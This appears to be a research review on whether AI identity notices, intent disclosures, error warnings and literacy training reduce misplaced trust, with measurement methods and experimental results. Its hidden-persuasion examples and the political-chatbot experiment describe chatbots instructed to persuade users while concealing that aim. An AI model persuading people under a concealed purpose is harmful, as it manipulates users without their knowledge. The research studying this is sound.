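# Do AI disclosure labels and literacy training reduce misplaced trust?

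## Misplaced trust and the measures proposed against it

Misplaced trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that exceeds what an AI system or its output deserves. A person may mistake a chatbot for a human, believe it has feelings, act on a wrong answer, or be persuaded by a chatbot without knowing that somebody set it up to persuade them. Governments and companies mostly respond by informing people, through notices in chat windows, labels on synthetic images, lines such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under the text box, and courses for employees. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

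Whether such a measure can work depends on the error in question, and "trusting AI too much" can mean at least four different ones.

### Four errors

Mistaken identity is the belief that a machine is a person, or that a person made something a machine produced. A customer makes this error when they complain to a shop's support chatbot, get a reply signed "Anna", and thank Anna for working late. So does a reader who mistakes a machine-written review for another customer's opinion.

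Over-attribution means crediting an AI system with understanding, feelings, care or consciousness beyond what the evidence supports. For example, someone may feel guilty about leaving a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, alone for a weekend, even though they know it is an app. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report from the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, likewise says that people can read and understand a clear label and still believe the chatbot is sentient. Its best-known example is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he announced that the company's chatbot had become sentient. He already knew the chatbot was a machine, so a label saying so would have told him nothing new.

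Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. For example, a traveller might book a flight because a chatbot wrongly said that the trip didn't require a visa. In a more serious case, lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses that case and distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A person who doubts a system may still accept its answer to save time. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting AI output that is right. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the right output and rejecting the wrong. A measure that only makes people warier can therefore reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance.

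Little is known about how common overreliance is outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Incidents in which people relied on a system without adequate checking grew in number between 2015 and 2025 and made up a sustained share of the total. But reported incidents are a poor guide to frequency, and the researchers concede that the documented harms from language models are often isolated cases. Experiments give a clearer view of the behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the experimenters varied. Accurate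 advice improved their scores, while faulty advice pushed scores below those of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant raised confidence even when it led to wrong answers.

The last of the four errors is hidden persuasion, in which a system changes someone's mind without that person knowing its purpose. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot on a neighbourhood website about a proposed rent law. The site's operator has instructed the chatbot to win support for the law, and the tenant leaves in favour of it. Everything the chatbot said may have been true. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) therefore argue that the wrong lies in the concealed purpose, which a notice that the speaker is a machine does not reveal.

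These errors can occur together, but none requires the others. The lawyers could make their mistake without thinking that a human had found their cases or that the program had feelings. Different kinds of over-attribution also seem to have different consequences. Freire and colleagues report a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with emotions were, if anything, slightly less likely to take it. This association cannot establish a cause, but it gives a reason to doubt that convincing users a chatbot has no feelings would make them check its answers.

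### ELIZA

For as long as chatbots have existed, people have sometimes known that they were using a machine without treating it as one. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. Users typed sentences on a remote typewriter, and the program typed replies.

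*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program's full mechanism, which was small. The program scanned each sentence for keywords and picked the one with the highest rank. A rule attached to that keyword cut the sentence into parts, and a second rule built a reply from them. To answer "It seems that you hate me", the program looked for "you" followed somewhere by "me" and put whatever stood between them into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you". When a sentence held no keyword, the program could fall back on a remark such as "Please go on". The largest keyword dictionary anyone had tried at the time held about 50 entries.

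Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects the patient's statements back. He chose it because a therapist can pretend to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, supplied the insight and background knowledge themselves, and then felt understood.

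Weizenbaum published the program's workings to dispel this illusion. His paper opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away", and argues that once readers understand the procedure, the magic "crumbles away" and they stop thinking of the program as "intelligent". A year later, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) described an incident that casts doubt on that hope. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program over a long period, asked to try it. After a few sentences she asked him to leave the room, even though, he wrote, "she knew she was talking to a machine".

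The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is a single anecdote, but this literature relies on it heavily. She may have wanted privacy simply because she was typing about her private life and didn't want her employer to read it, whatever she thought of the program. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and stay in the role, so some of what looked like belief may have been people following instructions. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, found archive versions of the well-known printed conversation that differ from the published one, and wondered for a time whether the women in these stories were composites. They have since become fairly sure of the secretary's name. They also quote Weizenbaum's 1976 conclusion that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".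 His evidence supports the milder claim that people who know they are using a program may still behave as though it understood them.

Weizenbaum mentions in *ELIZA* that some subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human, though he does not say how many. So some users of the first chatbot mistook it for a person, while others showed something like over-attribution.

Behaviour and speech are both unreliable signs of whether someone believes a chatbot is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that might lie behind the sentence "this chatbot is conscious". A company may say it as marketing, a survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a fan forum may be showing loyalty. Some users play along because the conversation is more fun that way, as people do with cartoon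 characters. Others half believe it, believe it outright, or hold it as a delusion that no evidence can shift. A user may also sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. A corrective message addresses a false belief in only some of these cases, because users who are playing along, for example, already agree with it.

### The measures

Seven measures recur in laws, company practice and research. The table gives the definition of each and the error it chiefly addresses.

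| Measure | Definition | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | A message telling a person that they are interacting with an AI system | Mistaken identity; in companion chatbots, also over-attribution |
| Intent disclosure | A message telling a person what an AI system's instructions direct it to achieve with them | Hidden persuasion |
| Content label | A visible mark saying that AI made or altered a text, image, audio clip or video | Mistaken identity |
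| Error warning | A general statement that an AI system can be wrong | Overreliance |
| Explanation | Information about the basis of an output, such as reasons, sources or a level of confidence | Overreliance and under-reliance |
| AI literacy training | Teaching people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them | Over-attribution and overreliance |
| Cognitive forcing | Interface design that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice | Overreliance |

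An identity notice describes who or what a person is talking to, while a content label describes a piece of content, which people may copy and share far from where they found it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr model intent disclosure on the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. An error warning covers everything a system produces, whereas an explanation covers a single answer. Freire and colleagues' example of an explanation is a banner stating that confidence in the response is low and recommending an independent check. Cognitive forcing might require a doctor to enter a diagnosis before seeing the system's suggestion.

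The remedies proposed for overreliance are the most varied. Under the AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems must stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Developers can also change the system itself, for instance by removing first-person pronouns, human voices and invented personal anecdotes, which Public Citizen lists as features that encourage users to see the system as a person.

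### The missing-fact assumption and its rivals

Most of these measures follow Weizenbaum's maxim in assuming that people err because they lack a fact and will correct themselves once told it. For such a measure to work, readers must not already know the fact, and they must notice the message, believe it, remember it when deciding, and be able to act on it. Cognitive forcing is the exception among the seven because it gives people no information. Literacy training is a partial exception because it can teach the skill of checking as well as facts.

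The assumption fits mistaken identity best, because people who make that error lack a fact that one sentence can supply. It fits hidden persuasion fairly well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on research which holds that people resist persuasion more when they recognise it, and this is hard to do when it looks like neutral help. The assumption fits overreliance less well, because learning that a chatbot can make mistakes does not tell a user which answers contain them. The user can only check every answer or discount them all, and discounting them all is under-reliance.

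One rival explanation is that people already know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, citing earlier work on sponsored social media posts, argue that a disclosure changes responses when it reveals an intent the audience had not noticed, and adds little when the intent was obvious. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask a question learns nothing from a banner identifying it as an AI system. The same notice could still inform someone answering a phone call or scrolling through a feed, and a notice about the system's purpose could inform nearly everyone.

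People may also know that a text comes from a machine but fail to think of it at the right moment. Freire and colleagues compare fluent machine language to a cloud that looks like a face: it gives the impression of a mind, and that impression may persist even when people know the source. They repeat the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's advice that users should occasionally step back from the conversation and recall how the system works. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed building such pauses into chatbots, which would periodically drop their character and remind users that they are playing a role. On this view, the timing of a reminder matters more than its wording, so a notice at the start of a two-hour conversation comes too early, and an interruption just before the user accepts an answer is more likely to work.

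Another possible explanation is that people know and remember that AI output can be wrong, but find checking it too much work. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users with limited time and mental capacity may rely on a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. Checking a summary of a long report properly, for example, means reading the report, which the user wanted to avoid. Skipping the check may even be sensible if errors are rare and would do little harm. A warning doesn't make checking easier, but a link from each claim to the passage it is based on might. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models improve, because more convincing output makes the remaining errors harder to spot. This explanation fits the lawyers who cited six invented cases less well. They could have looked the cases up in a legal database within minutes,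 and they filed their brief unaware that the cases didn't exist, so it seems more likely that they didn't know AI could invent cases.

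## How to tell whether a measure works

Asking people how much they trust AI before and after a warning or a course is easy, but it doesn't show whether the measure worked. Lower trust is an improvement only where trust was too high, and a general rating can't be used to identify those cases. People who relied on AI too much may now rely on it too little.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

Trust ratings are also a weak guide to what people do. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students gave good reasons for distrusting AI, such as invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more, but social barriers kept them from asking them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave people a language model's advice on logic questions and numerical estimates. Participants who were more familiar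 with such models thought more highly of the advice but did not follow it significantly more. In another experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the chatbot's competence was the only kind of trust measured that predicted whether people followed it, and it did so weakly (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship).

Ratings are still useful for studying trust itself. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skill with AI, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system. But the review concludes that a high or low score alone can't show good judgment, which depends on whether people's trust changes with the evidence about a system.

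### Overreliance and under-reliance as rates

To measure behaviour, researchers show people answers that they already know to be right or wrong, and record which ones people accept. This gives two rates:

Overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

Studies do not always report both overreliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported a separate figure for overreliance, but only eight reported one for under-reliance.

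Many studies also report an agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. This figure can mislead because people may agree with an AI without relying on it. A doctor who has already diagnosed pneumonia when the system suggests pneumonia has not followed its advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first answer and the advice are the same. Most researchers therefore ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and let people revise. The share of first answers that people change is the switch fraction, but it doesn't show whether the changes were for the better. Two narrower rates do:

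Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The largest body of data on this suggests that people rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, so a measure that only made these people warier would probably have made their decisions worse.

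These figures may not apply to chatbots. Most of the systems were classifiers that gave a verdict on a single case. In several of the datasets, people also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which chatbot users usually have not done when they ask a question. Asking for an answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so such experiments may find less overreliance than ordinary use would produce.

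For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines as the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a journey is 200 kilometres, reads an AI's estimate of 300 and settles on 250, the weight of the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. If the advice is 202, for example, a revision to 210 gives a weight of 5. The weight also measures only how much someone relied on the advice, not whether they should have, since a weight of 1 is good only if the AI's number is right.

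### Discrimination

What a measure should improve is people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, known as discrimination. The simplest index of it is a gap:

Discrimination gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything has a gap of zero, while someone with perfect judgment has a gap of 100 percentage points.

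Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a second index, called d-prime:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The same theory has a separate figure for a person's general leaning towards accepting or rejecting:

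c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

A negative c means people tend to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means they tend to reject it. Separating c from d′ matters because a measure can change how willing people are to accept answers without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the averages from Berger and colleagues, people accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. They were poor at telling good advice from bad and inclined to reject both.

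A study cannot estimate discrimination, meaning how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, if every answer in it is wrong. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make this point about tests for job candidates in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. A test that gives credit only for catching errors rewards suspicion, so they recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones. They also describe a correction for short tests, where a perfect score would make d′, the measure of discrimination, infinite. The correction adds one half to the number of errors caught and one to the number shown, so catching four out of four counts as 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

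### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that people using a chatbot accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Measure A is a stern warning that makes them warier of everything. Measure B helps them find the errors. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as good decisions. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

Good decisions = *a* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

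| | Baseline | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Discrimination gap | 40 points | 40 points | 58 points |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.70 |
| Good decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Good decisions if the AI is right 95% of the time | 88% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

Measure A reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 35%, but it also reduces acceptance of right answers by 15 points. It would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance. If the AI is right half the time, the gain and the loss cancel out. If it is right 95% of the time, right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the share of good decisions drops from 88% to 74.5%.

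Measure B reduces good decisions by 2 points when the AI is right and increases them by 20 points when it is wrong. Overall, it improves decisions if the AI is right less than about 91% of the time, and slightly worsens them above that. The value of scepticism therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make good decisions 95% of the time, a higher rate than any in the table.

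That last result seems wrong because the formula treats both errors as equally harmful, and often they aren't. Rejecting a right answer about a drug dose may only lead to a phone call to a pharmacist, while accepting a wrong one may put someone in hospital. Out of 100 answers from the more accurate AI, measure A prevents 0.75 wrong acceptances and causes 14.25 needless rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Measure B causes 1.9 needless rejections for each wrong acceptance it prevents, so it is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than 1.9 times as much harm.

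Peh and colleagues give the corresponding rule for a single answer. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and the AI is right 95% of the time, a person should reject an answer only when the warning sign they have noticed is at least 19 times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. An unfamiliar fact would rarely meet that standard, but a court case missing from every legal database would. People seem to follow such rules only loosely. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes a large body of research in which people adjusted their threshold too little for how common a signal was and how bad each error was. People who learned to doubt an unreliable chatbot might therefore keep doubting it after it improves.

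Real data show the same trade-off. Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure's decisions were 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, even though it scored worse on overreliance. Its tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice, but they sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, compared with 34% for the advice group.

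An error rate measured in an experiment may also differ greatly from the one a buyer or regulator faces. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87% in the ten datasets, and a measure that increases caution will look better with such systems than with one that is right 95% of the time. If a study reports separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, readers can put their own system's accuracy into the formula, although people may behave differently with a system that errs less often.

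Researchers also disagree about whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, gives an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and follows the AI has chosen sensibly, even in the rare case when the AI is wrong. Grading by outcome counts that case as overreliance, while grading by strategy depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Outcomes are easier to measure and most experiments use them, so an overreliance rate above zero does not prove that anyone was careless.

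### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Acceptance rates show whether behaviour changed, but not why. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with false answers from AI, distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which a person can attempt without success. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

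Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The customer may suspect a mistake (scepticism), open the fare conditions (attempted verification), find the clause that contradicts the chatbot (successful verification), and decide not to buy (no reliance). The process can fail at any point. The customer may have doubts but buy the ticket anyway, or read the conditions and misunderstand them. Or they may reject the answer without checking anything. That would look like good judgment in the data, even though they would have rejected a correct answer too.

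These failures need different remedies, but research seldom shows which one occurred. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. When a warning doesn't change reliance in an experiment, readers usually can't tell whether participants never became sceptical or became sceptical but didn't check.

The review also includes cases where people's self-reports did not match their behaviour. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people choosing between cars were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI as a source without significantly reducing the influence of specific AI-generated false claims. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and self-reported confidence cannot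 adequately replace measures of reliance.

Recording what people do while they work can fill some of the gap. Liu and colleagues, whose study the review includes, planted false information in a language model's responses while 77 people took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who overrelied most often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task properly. Some hesitated over the false information and then accepted it, which suggests they were sceptical but didn't verify it. Records of conversations alone are more limited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, notes that they show what users say next but little about what users believe or later decide. They also don't show whether a user checked a claim in another browser tab.

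Misplaced trust is also harder to measure in long conversations, because they may contain no single answer to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify a user who agrees with a chatbot's argument but ignores its recommendation. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the final version for writing tasks, and checking days or weeks later whether users achieved their goal for advice. Most experiments record neither, so the evidence is strongest for short tasks with clear right answers.

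### When a study finds no effect

Suppose 100 people see a warning, 100 others do not, and everyone receives one wrong answer. Fifty of the unwarned people accept it, compared with 45 of the warned people. The warning seems to have reduced overreliance by 5 percentage points, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that size. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. Here the range runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 9. Because it includes zero, the result is not statistically significant.

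Researchers often mistakenly report such a result as "no effect". The warning in this example might have prevented more than a third of the wrong acceptances, but the study was too small to tell. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. The same mistake occurs in research on AI warnings. Blanchard and colleagues write in one place that the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not alter how medical students took advice, and in another that it made no significant difference. Only the second wording is justified, because the trial's confidence interval was wide.

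An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, although no study can prove that it is exactly zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the limits of a negligible effect, such as 5 points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out an effect above the upper limit, and separately whether the data rule out an effect below the lower limit. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can treat the effect as negligible. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the limits.

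In the example with 100 people per group, the 90% interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 7, so the study cannot show equivalence. If each group instead had 5,000 people, and 2,500 accepted the wrong answer without the warning and 2,450 with it, the interval would run from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 0.6. That is well inside the limits, so the researchers could say that the warning made no practical difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could say the same of identity notices and persuasion, because their 90% interval of −1.97 to 2.08 points lay within limits of ±3.7. In a very large study, an effect can be statistically significant but negligible.

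The conclusion depends on the limits, so researchers should set and justify them in advance. Tomek and colleagues recommend starting from the smallest effect that would change a practical decision. If no such figure exists, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That is reasonable for a laboratory but less so for a regulator, because an effect can matter even if a study lacked the resources to detect it.

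### How many people a study needs

Sample size determines how small an effect a study can find. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, at a 5% significance level. For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* becomes:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

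Here p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates in the two groups. If each person judges one wrong answer, detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 50% to 40% takes about 385 people per group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed.

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. An experiment that split that many people into two groups and gave each person one wrong answer could reliably detect a fall in the share who accept it only if the fall was at least about 16 percentage points. Most experiments can detect smaller falls because they ask each person several questions, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people, since a trusting person tends to accept all ten.

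Showing that a measure does little harm can take many more people than showing that it helps. In the worked example, measure B cuts wrong acceptances from 50% to 30%, and a study would need about 90 people per group to detect this with 80% power. Measure B also lowers right acceptances from 90% to 88%. A study would need about 1,340 people per group to show with the same power that this loss is smaller than 5 points, using only a one-sided test for a loss.

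## Telling people that they are talking to an AI

An identity notice can only correct people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. In most experiments in chat windows, telling people that their partner was an AI made little difference. It made a considerable difference in two well-known experiments from 2019, one with sales calls and one with a game.

### A political chatbot with two kinds of notice

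Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an identity notice and an intent disclosure in July 2026, the week before the EU's notice requirement, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, began to apply. They recruited 1,500 UK adults and assigned each of them one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated their proposal on three questions, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers combined each set of three ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

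The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They had instructed the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its goal to itself. The chatbot received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt. Only the notice differed between the three groups:

| Group | Card before the chat | Banner during the chat | Average shift towards the policy |
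|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | None | None | 12.6 points |
| Identity notice | The EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person" | "you are chatting with an AI chatbot" | 13.1 points |
| Intent disclosure | The same card, plus "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, its quoted instructions, and the fact that these told it to hide its aim | "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

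The identity notice made no practical difference. Adjusted for people's initial attitudes, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points, and the equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Even at the favourable end of the 90% confidence interval, the notice would have removed only about a sixth of the chatbot's influence. Its effects on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulated they felt also fell within limits set in advance.

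The notice stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards. But people knew they were talking to an AI even without the notice. In every group, including the one that saw no notice, 98–99% said that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of the people who saw no notice, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to earlier work in which labels on static political messages did not reduce persuasion either. They do not extend their result to social media feeds, where readers may not know what produced a post.

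The intent disclosure cut the shift in attitudes by 6.8 points compared with the identity notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), or roughly half. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 proposals. Only 79.1% of people recalled this disclosure, so the average may understate its effect on those who took it in. The researchers estimated that effect by dividing the difference in attitudes by the difference in recall:

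Effect on people who recalled it = 6.66 ÷ (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points

The 0.014 is the share of people in the identity-notice group (1.4%) who wrongly remembered an intent disclosure. The 6.66 is the researchers' estimate, in this separate analysis, of how much less the intent disclosure group shifted than the identity-notice group. The calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who had forgotten it by the end. This assumption is doubtful, because someone can become wary at the start of a conversation and later forget why.

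### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result through persuasion knowledge, a term from consumer research for what people understand about attempts to influence them. This knowledge helps people resist those attempts. Telling people that they are talking to a machine adds little to it, because machines also do tasks that don't involve persuasion, such as giving directions and translating menus.

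The researchers' other measurements fit this account. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher than those who saw the identity notice on awareness that the chatbot was trying to influence them. They also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and 15.5% used a phrase such as "I doubt" or "not convinced" in their messages, compared with 7.5% of people who saw the identity notice and 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They did not become significantly angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer than people who saw no notice. However, the researchers asked about awareness and counterarguing after the final attitude rating, so the data cannot prove that awareness caused the resistance.

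The experiment used one model and one persuasion prompt, and the researchers chose proposals on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, and learning about the concealment may have put people off more than the aim itself. A regulator drafting a one-line notice would want to know which of these details mattered. The experiment also covered only a single conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to their fiftieth disclosure, when they may have stopped reading them.

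Intent disclosure also depends on honest deployers. The card in the experiment quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a campaign could describe the same chatbot as "providing information about housing policy". It would have a reason to do so, because people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The identity notice had no such effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

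### Weaker results for intent disclosure

Halving a chatbot's influence would be a large effect for a notice, and two other experiments found smaller effects. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with GPT-4 for three rounds, and then rated it again. Confidence fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 points when the instructions warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue.

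The difference of about 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. With 132 people in the warned group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the chatbot's effect. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that the chatbot kept at least half of its influence. A reduction as large as the one in the political experiment is therefore unlikely here, but the data are compatible with a reduction of a quarter.

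The warning was also much weaker. It was one sentence in a paragraph that went on to describe the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", and it did not mention a sponsor or concealment. Participants may also have needed it less, because a chatbot's purpose is fairly clear when someone claims the moon landing was faked and it replies with evidence against the claim.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure on shoppers. Across two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the titles to be sponsored. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people picked one. When the chatbot promoted them, 61.2% did. In a third group, the researchers labelled each sponsored book "Sponsored" and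 warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and 55.5% still picked one.

The disclosure removed 5.7 of the 34.4 percentage points that promotion had added, or about a sixth. This difference was not significant either. Based on the standard errors, the effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But many people seem not to have connected the labels with the chatbot's advice. When asked afterwards whether the system had favoured any products, and which ones, people who had seen the labels averaged only 35.1% for correct identification, compared with 17.9% for people who had seen none.

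At the end of the experiment, Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, then explained the whole experiment and offered the swap again. After the explanation, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the group that saw the labels, about as much as in the groups where the chatbot promoted books without labels. If the labels had fully informed people, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in the group that saw them.

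No experiment has separated the possible reasons why these results differ from the political one. The political disclosure was longer and more specific, and people had to stay on the page showing it. It also concerned opinions, which people can revise without giving anything up, whereas a sponsored novel may be a good choice for someone who wants a novel. The safest reading is that a detailed, prominent disclosure of intent can greatly reduce persuasion, while a brief warning or a "Sponsored" label may reduce it much less.

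### Is less persuasion better?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr automatically fact-checked the 12,681 factual claims their chatbot made and rated 95.7% of them accurate. The intent disclosure therefore mostly made people less responsive to true statements, which could count as a loss by the standard of appropriate reliance.

That standard fits poorly here, however, because an advocate can mislead by leaving out the other side's arguments. A chatbot that gives five true arguments for a flat tax and none against it deserves less influence than one that gives both sides, and a listener who knows it is one-sided has good reason to give what it says less weight. The experiment cannot show how much less weight is right. One way to find out would be to compare people's final attitudes with those of others who had heard the best arguments on both sides.

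The harm from suspicion is easier to see where experts largely agree on an answer. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the chatbot to argue truthfully for the consensus among academic economists. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

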